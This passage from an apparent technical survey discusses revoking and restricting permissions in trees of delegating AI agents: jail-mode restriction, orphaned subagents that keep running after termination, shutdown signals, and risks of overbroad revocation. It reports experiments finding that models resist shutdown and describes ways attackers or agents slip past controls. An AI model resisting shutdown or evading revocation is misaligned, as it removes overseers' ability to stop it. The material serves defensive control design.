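Propagation depends on the trigger. Dominance appears weak because the component follows the tree of mandates, not the tree of agents. If A and B have each given C a mandate, revoking A's mandate cancels the one C received from A, but not the one from B. The protocol could therefore stop everything under H, but in the second version, one cascade from A would not stop all of A's branch.

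An operator's revocation is grant-independent, because the operator can stop an agent whose mandate came from another agent. Its resilience is partial. After five of the eight triggers, the operator needs the human principal's approval to restart the interrupted work. This rule covers mandates that continue the revoked work, so it seems not to cover a new mandate from B for a different task.

The operator can sometimes avoid this approval by choosing which trigger to record. Suppose an operator stops A because of a suspected break-in. If the operator records the stop as a compromise, only the human principal can allow A's work to resume. If the operator records it as an ordinary operator decision, the operator can restart A and need only notify the human principal, by default within five minutes. The principal can then cancel the restart, but A may already have done further damage. A stricter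 rule would let the human principal change the recorded trigger before anyone restarts the agent.

Sato also covers agents that other agents create while running. The central component must check and record each new agent before it starts. The new agent can have only tools that its creator has, and by default it cannot create agents of its own. With these records, H could find F quickly, although B could still create F if it had the right to.

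### Restricting a branch before revoking it

If H suspects A but is not sure, H may not want to revoke anything yet. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose restricting what a branch can do while leaving its grants and credentials in place. An agent's current permissions are the operations that pass three tests:

1. The chain of grants allows the operation.
2. The branch's current mode allows it.
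3. The policy allows it, given what the system knows about the security of the agents in the chain.

Each test can only remove operations, so no agent can do more than its grants allow. A branch can be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. In jail mode, C might be able to read diagnostic material but not write to the database, publish or delegate to another agent.

Suppose C is working for A, and a monitor reports that A's security has deteriorated. The policy might let C keep reading the database but stop it from writing. If a write requires a recent report on A's condition and there isn't one, the system refuses the write. A warning can also affect agents higher in the chain. If C reads malicious content, the system can restrict the part of A's work that depends on C without treating all of A's work as compromised.

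The four distinctions do not fully describe this method, because they cover who has a permission but not how much of it an agent may use at a given moment. Its reach resembles that of a weak global revocation that H can easily reverse. Each request relies on one chain, so a restriction on A's branch need not affect C's work for B. C also cannot switch to B's chain just to escape a restriction on its work for A.

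Jail mode would be a useful first step before a shutdown. H could restrict A's branch this way, investigate, and then either revoke the permission or restore normal operation. The branch cannot grow while H decides, because it cannot delegate in jail mode. A mistaken restriction would probably be easier to undo than a mistaken shutdown, since nobody would have to rebuild the grants.

The method depends on something else to detect the problem and on every tool request passing through the control point. It does not cancel operations already in progress. Khan and Syed support it with worked examples and arguments from their rules, not with measurements. They acknowledge that overly broad rules would block legitimate work and overly narrow ones would miss agents that matter.

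### Agents that keep running

An agent's program can keep running after its permission is revoked, and ending the program does not revoke permissions the agent has passed on. Reid and colleagues describe subagents that continue to run, invisible and ungoverned, after their supervisor agent is terminated. If H only ended A's program, C, D and E could be orphaned in this way and still be able to write to the database.

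Reid and colleagues suggest that a supervisor should signal its subagents to stop when it stops, and that each agent should have a time limit so that an orphan eventually shuts down. They also suggest limiting the number of agents and their use of resources, to reduce the damage in the meantime. The shutdown signal is the weakest of these controls, because a supervisor that has crashed, or that an attacker controls, may never send it. A service that runs outside the agents and tracks which programs belong to the tree would be more reliable.

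If H instead revokes C's permission but leaves its program running, C cannot write to the database itself, but it could still use computing power or ask B to write something on its behalf. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on language models are particularly vulnerable to such requests, because they tend to treat a request from another agent as authorized, and recommend checking at each privileged action that the request has proper authority.

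H should therefore both revoke the permissions and end the programs. If the agents are dangerous, revoking first is safer, because any program H fails to find will be unable to use the database. Revoking first can leave a task half finished, and an agent without permission cannot undo its own changes. H could let a separate, trusted program do the repairs.

The agents may take a short time to stop after the revocation. In the June version of the draft, Sato warns that an attacker who controls an agent deep in the tree could exploit the time before the stop signal arrives. For systems in one region, the limit on this delay is 30 seconds. The draft also requires a fresh check of the mandate right before any irreversible action, much like the barriers that Zhu and Wang place where effects happen.

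A system could also ask the agents to stop, but this depends on their cooperation. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that experiments have reproduced resistance to shutdown in models from several companies. An instruction to stop is only one influence on a model's output. But the output has no effect until a program carries it out, so whoever controls that program's permissions can stop the agent without its agreement.

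*ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test whether agents comply. It inserts a request to stop into a recorded task, in one of six scenarios that resemble real interruptions. The agent can check the request's digital signature to tell a genuine order from an attacker's message. These tests concern an agent's own shutdown, so they do not show whether A would carry out an order to stop C, D and E. An agent might stop its own work when asked but fail to stop its subagents, or the reverse. Until there is good evidence on this, H should not rely on A to shut down A's branch.

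### The case against using the strongest combination every time

The most forceful revocation is global, overriding, resilient and grant-independent. The power to make such a revocation is dangerous, even though it may seem the safest choice in an emergency.

The most obvious drawback of stopping everything below an agent is lost work. In VERA's tests, this often removed agents that still had legitimate support. It may also leave a lot to repair. Under Sato's rules, a human must review any task that stopped unfinished after an irreversible action, and nobody can reuse the affected records until someone has repaired them or reversed the changes. If H stops 200 agents in the middle of such tasks, 200 reviews could be waiting while H's staff are still dealing with the original incident. Reid and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests start approving them by reflex. An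 overly broad shutdown could therefore make the restart less safe.

Revokers can also be mistaken or hostile. An attacker who steals a supervisor's right to make overriding revocations could disable the agents that watch for intrusions. In the 2017 framework, H can recover by taking away the stolen right, which makes the attacker's prohibitions lapse. But H has to notice the attack first, and the system could go unmonitored until then.

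H might therefore share the right to override with only one or two trusted people, and give others only the power to suspend an agent. H would then confirm or lift each suspension, as in the emergency procedure that Cramer and colleagues proposed in 2016. This keeps the first response fast without letting every supervisor exclude an agent permanently, but if H is away, the suspended agent has to wait for a decision.

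It also matters who may lift a prohibition. If only the issuer can, a mistaken prohibition could remain in force after that person leaves the company. If any operator can, one stolen account is enough to undo the shutdown. Requiring the human principal's approval after a compromise, as Sato does, is safer, but only if the principal is available. An organization that adopts this rule should name a deputy in advance, and the deputy's account should not depend on any system the agents can change.
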